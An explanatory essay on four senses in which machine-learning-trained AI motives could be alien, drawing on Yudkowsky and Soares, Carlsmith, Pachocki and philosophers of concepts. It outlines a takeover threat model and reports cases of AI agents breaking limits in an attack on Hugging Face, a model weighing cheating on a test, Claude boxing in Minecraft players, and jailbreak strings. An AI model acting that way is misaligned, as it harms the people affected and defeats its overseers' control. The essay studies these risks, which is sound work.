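# Four ways the motivations of machine-learning-trained AI could be alien

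## The claim that AI motives will be alien, and four things it can mean

The claim that artificial intelligence will have alien motives concerns systems produced by machine learning, in which developers adjust a program against examples until its output is good enough instead of writing its rules by hand. It holds that such a system can behave as its makers want throughout testing and still favour things, or favour them for reasons, that would be foreign to any human being. The claim is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They predict that an AI far more capable than people would wipe out humanity. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, replies that AI motives may plausibly be alien but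 that catastrophe does not follow from this alone.

In this debate, "motivation" means whatever in a system makes it favour some actions or outcomes over others, whether or not the system has feelings or is conscious.

### How a language model comes by its dispositions

Most of the argument is about large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. Billions of adjustable numbers determine what it outputs for a given text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, software runs through an enormous amount of mostly human writing, has the model guess each next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more probable. Early models such as GPT-2 went through only this stage, as Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Won't LLMs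 be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page of their book's online supplement.

A model at this point will continue a recipe or a threat equally well. The second stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant. The model writes answers to requests, a person or another AI model scores them, and the software adjusts the model's numbers so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. This is reinforcement learning. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, describes two ways in which developers now try to instil good conduct. In the first, a rater, usually an AI, checks the model's actions against a written specification or "constitution" and rewards them accordingly. This can work very well in the average case, but it depends heavily on which situations the raters covered. In the second, which draws on pre-training, developers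 write texts that show good conduct, or steer the model towards the examples of good conduct in what it has read. This can fail when the model is later trained on very hard objectives, because it can learn to distort its well-meaning reasoning until that reasoning permits whatever achieves the goal.

A system's training distribution is the range of situations its training examples come from. Inputs unlike those examples are "out of distribution". Generalization is how the system behaves on inputs that were not in its training. Any real use of an assistant requires some generalization, because developers cannot anticipate the full variety of requests. Carlsmith therefore counts the decent behaviour of deployed assistants as some evidence that their training carries over to new inputs.

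Developers cannot directly specify a motive in either stage of training. Training scores what the model writes, and different motives can produce the same writing. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a painting robot in another page of the supplement, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...* An AI trained to paint a barn red may come to care about red barns. It may also come to prefer smooth, regular arm movements, approving looks from the owner or bright colours, all of which would lead it to paint the barn red. They think a mixture of such preferences is most likely.

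Suppose a developer wants a model to learn rule *f*, but a different rule, *g*, gives the same answer on every training example. Both rules then get identical scores, so the scores provide no basis for preferring one to the other. Which rule the model learns depends on other things, such as its architecture and earlier training. *f* and *g* can give different answers on inputs outside the training distribution, and the training scores don't measure how much they differ there.

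Yudkowsky and Soares cite human evolution as a case in which this has already happened. Natural selection "trained" people to reproduce, yet people did not rush to use sperm and egg banks when these made it possible to have hundreds of offspring. They also ran an online poll asking whether respondents would pay one dollar so that a million children, born to consenting parents, would each carry one of the respondent's chromosomes, the genetic equivalent of having about 21,739 children. Of more than 1,500 people, 48.9 per cent said no, and at a price of $10,000 the share who accepted fell to 30 per cent. They ask readers not to take the poll too seriously, and Yudkowsky's social media followers are hardly a fair sample, but the sperm bank example is enough to support the point without it.

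They add that an AI's current behavior is a balance among many internal forces, and that the same forces may balance differently if the AI's intelligence or inputs change.

Researchers disagree about how humanlike a model becomes inside when it is trained on human text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, it makes sense to reason about an assistant's psychology roughly as one would about a person's. Anthropic's *persona selection model* post compares the Assistant to a character in a story that the AI generates. Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare the model to an excellent actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar, each as an individual. She does not become drunk by learning this, and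 being drunk would make her predictions worse, since she might confuse one customer with another. They infer that a system that has learned to predict millions of writers need not resemble any of them inside, and that anyone who thinks the performer becomes like the character needs to give a further argument. Either account could be true of a model that answers honestly in every test.

### The argument in four steps

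Carlsmith reconstructs the central argument of the book as follows.

1. AI systems that developers make with anything like current techniques will have a complex tangle of strange, alien drives, which happened to produce highly rated behaviour in training.
2. What such a system most wants will be a world that is basically worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent system with these drives will be in a position to get what it most wants, because it will be able to take over the world and then optimize hard for its values.
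4. So if anyone builds superintelligence with such techniques, it will take over and produce a world that is basically worthless by human standards.

*If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...* says that "a complex tangle of machinery" seems to underlie the behavior of present systems. It says that training on human data does give an AI a better chance of caring about human concepts, because it makes those concepts more salient in the AI's thinking, but that this probably doesn't help much. It argues that an AI may have drives loosely connected with kindness or friendship and still not care about those things in the way people mean them, which is a narrow target.

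The second step rests mainly on two ideas from the *Resources for Chapter 5* page, that human beings are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. An AI that arranged the world to suit some other purpose would therefore have no particular reason to include people or what they value, even if it bore them no malice. The third step concerns what a superintelligence could do to bring about such a world, and it assumes that the system will push its preferences as far as they go.

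An older argument has the same structure. In a talk in December 2025, Joe Carlsmith replaced the tangle of alien drives with motives that are "not exactly right" and kept the other steps. The AI might then share every human value but one, such as the dislike of boredom. The worry, known as the fragility of value, is that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values ends in a world with almost nothing of worth in it. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says the book does not rely heavily on near misses of this kind because current technology is too crude to achieve them. He expects an AI's values to fit roughly on the training distribution but to have their maximum outside it, very far from where the developers hoped. Step one therefore assumes a larger departure from human values than the small error the older argument needed.

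### How the word "alien" shifts

In the first footnote of his essay, Carlsmith defines a motivation as "human-like" if human-like concepts give it its structure, whether or not any human has it. He uses the stock example of the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If this AI means by "paperclip" what people mean, its motivation counts as human-like, although no one has ever wanted such a thing.

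He does not keep to this definition. When he gives reasons to think that current systems are alien, he cites image classifiers, programs that sort pictures by what they show. Adding a little static to a photograph of a gorilla can make such a program label it a school bus, though a person would still see a gorilla. He also cites reasoning that a model wrote out while considering whether to cheat in a test. It contains phrases such as "they parted disclaim marinade", repeated over and over. He says these passages give him a creepy sense of a strange mind, though he thinks it an open question how to interpret them. Elsewhere he tells readers to ignore unfamiliar machinery and look at the behaviour of the system as a whole, since human behaviour also comes from a messy mix of heuristics. Near the end he says that, once deception and faulty evaluation are ruled out, alien-ness is centrally a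 failure of generalization.

These criteria can classify the same system in opposite ways. Developers training for helpfulness might get a paperclip maximizer that is helpful throughout, without pretence, because helpful acts happen to yield paperclips in the training environment. Its motives are human-like by the footnote's criterion, but the system is alien by the later remark's because it stops being helpful wherever unhelpful acts yield more paperclips.

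Yudkowsky and Soares use the word at least as freely. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* they apply it to the directions in which AIs steer, to their drives and to their psychology in general. Their examples include conversations between language models that turn into gibberish, GPT-5 prose that human readers find terrible and other models rate as delightful, and "jailbreaks", odd strings of text that reliably make a model drop its rules. They also cite Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them. The second step of the argument requires AIs to want strange things, and only some of this strange behaviour suggests that they do.

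*An Alien Mind*, which OpenAI published on 6 September 2026, uses "alien" in its title and once more near the end, to describe an intellect that might exceed the human one. Pachocki uses the word to refer to AI's origin and to the limits of human understanding. He writes that AI is "grown more than designed", through one simple optimization step repeated many times with vast computing power. Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they can't describe its action as a whole in terms they fully understand. Because this process differs so deeply from the one that made human minds, he thinks nobody should assume that AI will keep to human principles by default or extend them to new cases as a person would.

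His example is the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents obeyed one limit, against manipulating people to get in, but broke others that the same training was supposed to teach. In Pachocki's account, they had learned a principle but applied it to fewer cases than their trainers intended. He does not say that they wanted something no human wants. His claim is therefore narrower than the first step of the book's argument, and a reader who takes both to mean that "AI is alien" will think OpenAI's chief scientist has conceded more than he has.

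### Four places in a choice

A simple model of choice helps to separate these meanings by marking the places where an AI's choice could depart from a human one. The system represents an input *x* using its stock of concepts, which philosophers call its ontology. It then evaluates the available actions, as represented in those concepts, and takes the one that ranks highest. Training determines how this process works on inputs from the training distribution, and the same machinery somehow extends to inputs from outside it. A real neural network has no parts labeled this way, and Carlsmith leaves open how far current systems are well understood as having motivations at all.

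A departure at the input is an alien sensitivity, meaning that a feature of *x* that people would not notice, or would dismiss as irrelevant, changes what the system does. The doctored gorilla and the jailbreak strings are examples.

An AI's motives could be alien in their representation if the system makes choices using an alien concept, one that sorts cases differently from any human concept. This is the only departure that would count as alien under Carlsmith's footnote.

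An alien terminal value would be part of how an AI evaluates things. A terminal value is something an agent favours for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something it favours as a means. A terminal value is alien if no human holds it, whether or not people have a concept of the thing valued. The paperclip maximizer therefore has an alien terminal value, even though its concepts are ordinary.

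The last kind, unpredictable extrapolation, concerns how motives extend to new cases. An AI's motives are alien in this sense if informed people cannot forecast its behaviour outside the training distribution. Unlike the other kinds, this one depends on the people who study the system as well as on the system itself. Pachocki mostly uses "alien" in this sense.

Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky and Soares divide the meanings of "alien" this way, and some of their examples are hard to classify. When Claude boxed in Minecraft players, for example, it might have been applying an odd concept of protection, or an ordinary one that went wrong in an unfamiliar setting.

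A hypothetical example shows how the four meanings differ. A company trains an assistant to answer customers' questions, and the assistant passes every honesty test in training. The company hopes the assistant recognizes lies the way people do and avoids them for the reasons a decent person would. Each assistant described below has the same test results but differs from what the company hopes for in only one way.

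- The assistant with an alien concept wants its customers to be well informed, as a good human adviser would, but picks out misleading statements by a category that agrees with the human one in every test and divides other cases as no human category does (Carlsmith calls one such near-twin of honesty "schmonesty").
- The assistant with an alien terminal value understands lying exactly as people do and tells the truth only because truthful answers have so far drawn more replies that end in a full stop, which is what it wants for its own sake.
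- The assistant with an alien sensitivity understands lying and cares about honesty as people do, except that two consecutive spaces in a question, which no test happened to contain, make it lie.
- The assistant with unpredictable extrapolation shares people's concept of lying, their reasons for avoiding it and their sense of what is relevant, yet nobody who knows its record can forecast whether it would lie to prevent a disaster, because training never set honesty against anything so weighty.

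Someone who knew about the full stops could predict the second assistant's lies fairly well, and an engineer who found the double space could predict the third's. The fourth has no strange component to find, and a scrupulous human employee who had never faced such a choice might be just as hard to predict.

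## Alien concepts: motives framed in categories humans do not use

Here, a concept is a way of sorting cases. A person who has the concept of a chair can tell chairs from stools and tables, including chairs of an unfamiliar design. A concept is alien if it draws a boundary where no human concept does, regardless of how the system computes that boundary. A system that always agrees with people about what is a chair therefore has the human concept, even if it recognizes chairs by a calculation no brain performs.

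Some alien concepts are closer to human ones than others. A near miss agrees with a human concept in almost every case people encounter but differs from it in the others. Near misses are the hardest alien concepts to notice, because anyone watching the system will assume it has the human concept. Other alien concepts match no existing human concept, but people could learn them from examples or teaching, as physics students learn what entropy is. Once people have learned such a concept, it is no longer alien. Still others might be impossible for humans to learn, for instance because applying them requires tracking thousands of quantities at once.

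### Why examples cannot fix a concept

Philosophers showed long before machine learning that a finite set of examples fits more than one concept. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for any object that is either examined before a certain future date and green, or not examined before then and blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first statement implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be green, while the second implies that they will be blue.

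The obvious objection is that "grue" is an artificial word with a date in its definition. Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, otherwise bleen", so to them green is the concept with a date in it.

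Saul Kripke made a similar point about rules in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Their past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", a function that equals the sum when both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise. For 68 + 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. Their past answers don't show which function they were following.

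People face both puzzles too, yet they agree about emeralds and sums. The examples alone don't produce that agreement. People also have similar brains and needs, which make "green" the easy guess. Grue and quus show that if an AI's concepts match human ones, something besides the training examples must explain the match. They don't prove that its concepts will be alien. Carlsmith objects to arguments that stop at "too many functions fit the data", since machine learning systems often generalize well to new inputs. The objection is fair, but it doesn't establish how well they generalize to cases nobody has checked.

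### Honesty and schmonesty

Carlsmith imagines two AIs that are alike except that one is motivated by the human concept of honesty and the other by "schmonesty". Both behave honestly in training and evaluation, and neither is pretending. He gives no rule for either concept, but it is easy to think of a pair of rules that would produce the behavior he describes. For instance, the company from the earlier example might have trained its customer assistant only on answers of one or two sentences.

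- An answer is honest if the speaker believes every sentence in it and does not expect the whole to leave the listener with a false belief.
- An answer is schmonest if the speaker believes every sentence in it and does not expect any single sentence, or any two neighbouring sentences, to leave the listener with a false belief.

The two rules always agree on answers of one or two sentences. Suppose a customer asks whether the new kettle is more reliable than the old one, and the assistant knows that it breaks just as often. It answers, "Nearly all the faults in the old kettle came from its heating element. The new kettle has a different heating element." Both sentences are true but together they mislead, so both rules forbid the answer. If the assistant puts a third true sentence between them, "Both kettles come in white or black", the answer is just as misleading and still dishonest, but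 it is now schmonest. No human idea of honesty, strict or lax, makes a deception acceptable because a remark about colour interrupts it.

An assistant that acts on schmonesty rejects schmishonest answers as firmly as a scrupulous person rejects dishonest ones, even when this sets back its other aims somewhat. It isn't looking for a loophole. The problem is only that schmonesty and honesty rule out slightly different answers.

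Carlsmith compares the difference between human and AI concepts to a difference between two people, Bob and Sally, who both care deeply about honesty. They agree in nearly all everyday cases but would apply the word differently in some far-fetched ones. If you trust Sally to be honest in some unusual situation, Carlsmith thinks you shouldn't expect Bob to be dishonest in it merely because his concept differs slightly from hers, though the difference is a reason for some doubt. Whatever safety comes from human-like concepts already tolerates the variation among humans. Whether an AI's concepts are also close enough is then a question of degree.

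The comparison is less helpful than it seems, because human disagreements about honesty tend to run along familiar lines, such as whether white lies count or whether silence can deceive. People can ask Bob about these, but nobody would think to ask an assistant whether a misleading pair of sentences becomes acceptable when something separates them. The difference may be small in both cases, but people know roughly where to look for it in Bob. Whether such a small difference would be dangerous depends on what the system can do in the cases where its concept of honesty differs from the human one.

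### Asking the system what it means

If an AI understands more than its trainers can check, the trainers might try to have it report what it knows in terms they understand. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, examines this plan. In its main example, an AI controls a vault that holds a diamond. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look perfect, but the AI's internal model of the vault might still represent the diamond as missing.

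The trainers therefore add a "reporter", a component that takes in the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where they know the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would get perfect scores on these cases. A direct translator finds whatever in the AI's model corresponds to the diamond and reports on that. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer. The two give the same answer whenever the person would be right, which includes every training case. They give different answers when the picture in front of the camera would fool the person.

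This problem gets worse as the AI's concepts get stranger. A direct translator has to connect the AI's categories with human ones, and the translation becomes more complex as the gap between them grows. A human simulator needs only a model of how people judge what they see. Training that favours the simpler solution could then favour the simulator. Christiano and his colleagues were looking for a training method that would work even in the worst case, and they kept finding counterexamples to the methods they considered. They did not claim that training would produce a simulator in practice.

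The human simulator also shows that an answer in ordinary words is weak evidence that the AI is using an ordinary concept. An assistant that acts on schmonesty could explain honesty very well, because it has read what people write about the subject.

### When the picture of the world changes

A motive can also start out framed in human concepts that later stop applying. Peter de Blanc described this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent that plans ahead uses a model of the world, and its goal assigns values to things or states in that model. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, those things or states may not appear in the new model. The goal then has no definite meaning until the agent decides how parts of the new model correspond to parts of the old one.

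De Blanc proposed a way to do this for simple agents whose models consist of a finite list of states. The agent looks for a probabilistic mapping between the two lists under which both models predict, as nearly as possible, the same effects of its actions. It then values each new state at the average value of the old states to which the mapping assigns it:

*U*<sub>new</sub>(*s*) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *p*(*t* | *s*) · *U*<sub>old</sub>(*t*)

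Here *s* is a state in the new model, *t* ranges over the states in the old one, and *p*(*t* | *s*) is the weight the mapping gives to *t* as the counterpart of *s*. The method works when the old model was a less detailed version of the new one. If two mappings fit equally well, the agent cannot use fit to choose between them, even though they may lead it to want different things.

Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with scruples about lying. The AI might have learned its concept of lying within one basic picture of the world, comparable to Newtonian physics. Once it thinks in terms of something like quantum mechanics, the concept may no longer apply to things in the same way. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives a more drastic example. It distinguishes changing a belief about a particular thing (there is a dog called Fido) from changing a belief about a whole class (there are really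 no such things as dogs). An AI could have sound safety rules about human beings and then stop believing that the category "human being" refers to anything real.

Human history gives reasons for both worry and calm about what happens to motives when concepts change. People learned that tables are mostly empty space and went on caring about their furniture, because the old concept fit easily into the new account. Someone whose deepest concern was to save people from witchcraft had a harder time after learning that witches don't exist. Honesty seems closer to the furniture case, since speakers, listeners and false beliefs would survive almost any revision of physics, though a revised theory of minds would threaten it more.

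### Why an AI's concepts might match ours anyway

The main argument against alien concepts is that the structure of the world makes some categories more useful than others. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but temperature, pressure and volume summarize nearly everything about them that affects anything far away. Wentworth conjectures that most of the world is like this, that human concepts mostly track such summaries, and that a wide range of minds would find the same summaries useful and so learn them. If so, "green" is a better category than "grue" for reasons that don't depend on human brains.

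How alien an AI's concepts become may depend on the kind of concept. According to *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an AI that has learned to identify dogs reliably will probably not drift towards a stranger notion of a dog, since there may be no better way to tell what people count as a dog than by the features people use. In mathematics and physics, however, humans keep replacing their concepts with more useful ones, and a more capable system could be expected to continue doing so. The essay also discusses concepts that people invent for a purpose, such as the pawn in chess, which nobody would think of without first having the game. It's not obvious which kind of concept honesty is, because it describes something real about how information passes between people, but its boundaries depend a good deal on what people have needed from one another.

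In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, a testable idea related to Wentworth's. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation of that input. The hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. To test this, they took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that an image network represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. On average, the two lists had more items in common when the language model was more capable.

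*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) weakened this result by showing that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Several popular similarity measures depend on a quantity that grows with the size of the networks. For two unrelated representations with *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> numbers, compared on *n* inputs, its expected size is *d*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub>/(*n* − 1) rather than zero. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper networks offer more chances of a lucky match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs many times, so that a picture of a dog might go with a caption about a bridge, and counting only the similarity that exceeded what shuffled pairs produced. After this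 correction, agreement about overall structure largely disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which items are near neighbours, though not about how near they are.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested the similarity between image and text networks that Gröger and colleagues had found to survive. They pointed out that among only 1,024 items, a picture's nearest neighbours need not be very similar to it, so they enlarged the pool. The score based on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 at 1,024 items to 0.008 at 15 million. An image network would match a car with other cars seen from the same angle, while a language model matched its caption with other captions about the same model of car. Pairs of networks that had both learned from images, or both from text, did not show this drop. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text networks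 share broad categories but organize the detail within them differently. They suspect that Gröger and colleagues had found the same broad overlap.

Language models also resemble one another less deeply than one might expect. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that they agreed mostly in how they take in their input, not in the later processing that turns it into an answer. Untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864 on a common similarity measure, while trained models scored 0.612. Some of that gap could come from the measure, which is one of those Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated. Still, much of the similarity between trained models evidently does not come from their having discovered the same truths about the world.

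None of these experiments compares a network with a person, and two networks could converge on the same alien concept. A near miss would also produce a broad overlap of categories, because honesty and schmonesty have the same neighbours and differ only in fine detail, which is where Koepke and colleagues found that agreement fails. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a further difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state switches on for horses, and also for cows on a dark night. It might stand for "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or stand for "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. Similarity scores give no way to decide between these readings, and Kripke's puzzle poses the same problem.

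### Having a concept and acting on it

Pre-training on human text gives a more direct reason to expect human concepts in language models. To predict what people write about honesty, a model has to keep track of what they count as honest. Carlsmith contrasts this with natural selection, which could not have given humans the goal of reproductive fitness as such, because until recently no human had the concept. A language model has the concepts of honesty and helpfulness before anyone trains it to be honest or helpful, so that training can use them.

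But an AI can understand a concept without being motivated by it, just as a con artist can understand honesty very well. Carlsmith accepts this, and claims only that learning human concepts early makes them more likely to shape the AI's motives. That seems right, though it is hard to say how much more likely. A model could even have both concepts, using honesty to predict what people will approve of and schmonesty to choose its own words. Researchers who found the human concept inside such a model would still not know which of the two it acted on.

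Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, often finds features that people recognize. Carlsmith counts this as evidence for human-like concepts but warns of "serious selection effects". Researchers may label a feature by looking for a pattern in the inputs that activate it most strongly, and they are less likely to report a feature if they see no pattern. The label can also mislead. A feature that tracked schmonesty would activate on the same clear examples as one that tracked honesty, so researchers would label it "honesty".

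### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess allows a test with less of this bias, or none. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many close matches between human chess concepts and what the program represents. This is good evidence for convergence, at least in a domain as small and rule-bound as chess.

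In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that humans do not already have. They criticize interpretability researchers for trying to "shoehorn" machine knowledge into existing human knowledge. They defined a concept as a direction in the program's internal representation and found candidates by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. A direction qualified if positions along the chosen line consistently scored higher on it than those along the rejected lines, or consistently lower when the plan was to avoid something.

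Schut and colleagues then kept only the candidate concepts that were both teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplify it and checked whether that version then found the right moves in new positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To test whether a concept was new, they ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero and kept only concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

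Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the last stage. Each tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The correct answer was the move AlphaZero would play. Their scores went from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

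One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left a small weakness that made it worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the combination went against what strong players are taught. On puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

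Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and the sample is too small to show more than that. With four puzzles per concept before the lesson and about as many after, a single move can decide whether a concept counts as learned. There was also no comparison group, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for odder moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, though they think players at this level do that anyway. It is also hard to say what the concepts are, and the researchers admit that it is "not immediately clear" what the two puzzles they describe have in common.

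If the result holds up, it shows that a system can act on learnable concepts that the best human experts lacked. It can't show whether there are unlearnable ones, because the method discards any concept it cannot teach to another network. It discarded most of the candidates. Some of those were surely noise, or applied to only one position, and nobody knows whether the others included anything that a human could never grasp. The concepts are also about how to win, an aim AlphaZero shares with every chess player, so the study offers no example of an alien concept in what a system wants for its own sake.

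A study of another chess program gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues tried to detect six standard concepts, such as control of the centre, in the successive layers of a network that plays at grandmaster level. They succeeded up to 85 per cent of the time in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent of the time in the deep ones. They interpret this as a drift towards "alien representations". But failing to find a human concept in a layer does not mean that an alien one has replaced it. The last layers have to produce a move, and a network can discard information about the centre once it has used it.

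### Can a concept be wholly foreign?

Philosophers have long disputed whether a mind could have concepts that no human could ever share, and AI has revived the dispute. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think it plausible that systems such as AlphaGo, the Go-playing relative of AlphaZero, already have "alien content", which humans do not or cannot express. They start from the common view that what a word means depends partly on the speaker's history and surroundings, not just on what is in the speaker's head. An AI's internal states come from a history quite unlike a human life, so they may be about different things than human states are, and different facts may determine what they are about.

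Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a completely untranslatable way of thinking makes no sense. To treat a creature's noises as speech, we have to find that many of them express beliefs, and we can only do that by assuming the creature is mostly right, by our standards, about the things around it. If we could translate nothing, we would have no grounds for calling the noises a language, so any evidence that the creature's conceptual scheme is wholly foreign would equally be evidence that it has no conceptual scheme.

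Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson had confused what exists with what we could recognize. He imagined people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They could not understand the theory of relativity, but a philosopher among them would be wrong to use Davidson's argument to conclude that there was nothing to understand. We might likewise be unable to understand some other mind's concepts.

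Nagel seems to be right that alien concepts could exist. But this matters less for a question about motives than it might seem, because a category that guides choices can be important whether or not it counts as a concept. A follower of Davidson could deny that AlphaZero has concepts in the full sense, since it doesn't speak, but it would still beat grandmasters. Davidson's argument also doesn't rule out near misses, because these overlap almost entirely with human concepts.

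Davidson does raise a problem for near misses elsewhere in the same paper. He argued that when someone says something odd, nothing in principle settles whether they have a different concept or the same concept and a false belief. The assistant that gave the three-sentence answer about kettles might have a strange idea of honesty, or it might have the usual one and not realize that the customer would draw the wrong conclusion. With a machine, we can at least try telling it what the customer will conclude and asking the question again. If it was merely mistaken, it will now mention that the new kettle breaks as often as the old one, whereas an assistant that acts on schmonesty would accept the correction and give the same answer.

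## Alien terminal values: wanting for its own sake what no human wants

An assistant that acts on schmonesty wants almost what an honest person wants, and it goes wrong only where the two concepts differ. Replacing its concept with the human one would fix it completely. The same repair would do nothing for the paperclip maximizer, which may already distinguish paperclips from other objects exactly as people do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in a 2003 paper as a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips and which turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into factories for them.

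People want paperclips too, but not in this way. A manufacturer wants them for the money, and a collector may want them for their own sake, but a galaxy full of identical ones would mean nothing to her. Values can also be alien in their proportions. Suppose an AI values friendship, honesty and tidy desks for their own sake, as some people do, but cares about tidiness a million times more than the other two. No human ranks outcomes this way, so the AI's values are alien as a set.

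### How strange a want can be

Some philosophers doubt that a person could want absolutely anything for its own sake. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who tells someone, "I want a saucer of mud." When asked what for, he says it isn't for anything. The other person will then look for some way the mud seems good to him. Perhaps it is a symbol, or he enjoys it, or he wants something to call his own. If he rejects every such suggestion and insists that he just wants it, Anscombe thought, his words no longer make sense.

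But Anscombe also wrote that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get, and a machine could show that sign. A household robot might fill saucers with mud, hide them from anyone who might wash them, and find its way round locked doors to reach the garden. Warren Quinn, in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), imagined a man with a bare disposition to turn on every radio he sees, though not in order to hear anything. Quinn argued that this disposition gives the man no reason to turn the radios on. It would still explain why he does. In the debate about AI, that is enough for a disposition to count as a motivation, even if it fails Anscombe's test. Her question is still useful for telling an odd want from an alien one. If the robot collects mud because worms live in it, and it values the company of worms, a person can at least see the point, so the want is odd rather than alien.

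Derek Parfit's case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is stranger because the man's concerns are familiar and only their pattern is not. He cares about his future pleasures and pains as other people do, except that he never cares about those on future Tuesdays. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that it will hurt and that he will be the one in pain, and when Tuesday comes he minds as much as anyone. Parfit considered this irrational. Sharon Street replied in 2009 that a fully coherent person of this kind would simply be starting from different values, without making a mistake.

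Even a very intelligent AI might not notice such an irrationality in itself and drop it, though someone who sides with Parfit might hope it would. Parfit's man already knows all the relevant facts, and it is hard to say what further discovery would change his mind. Someone who had watched him plan for every other day of the week would also have no reason to suspect that anything was wrong. Developers are in a similar position if their training examples leave out the cases that would reveal the problem.

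### From many possible drives to alien ones

The argument that training will produce alien values begins with the barn-painting robot from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The robot might acquire stray drives for smooth movements, approving looks or bright colours, all of which people have too. The example shows that a trained system may want something its makers did not intend, which is enough to cause trouble, but an unintended value need not be alien. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that most of the drives that would earn good scores are drives no human has. That may be true if one counts the possibilities, but training doesn't pick among them at random, so it also matters which ones it produces most easily.

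Evolution is the main example of an optimizing process whose products want something other than what it optimized for. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more surviving descendants, and it produced creatures that want sweet food, sex, friendship and status. These wants went along with reproduction in the conditions early humans lived in, but they no longer reliably do. Besides the poll about chromosomes, Yudkowsky and Soares mention a simpler one in which only 57 per cent of respondents said they would accept having a thousand children they would never know. They also point out that modern people eat very differently from their ancestors, although the tastes that guide them are old.

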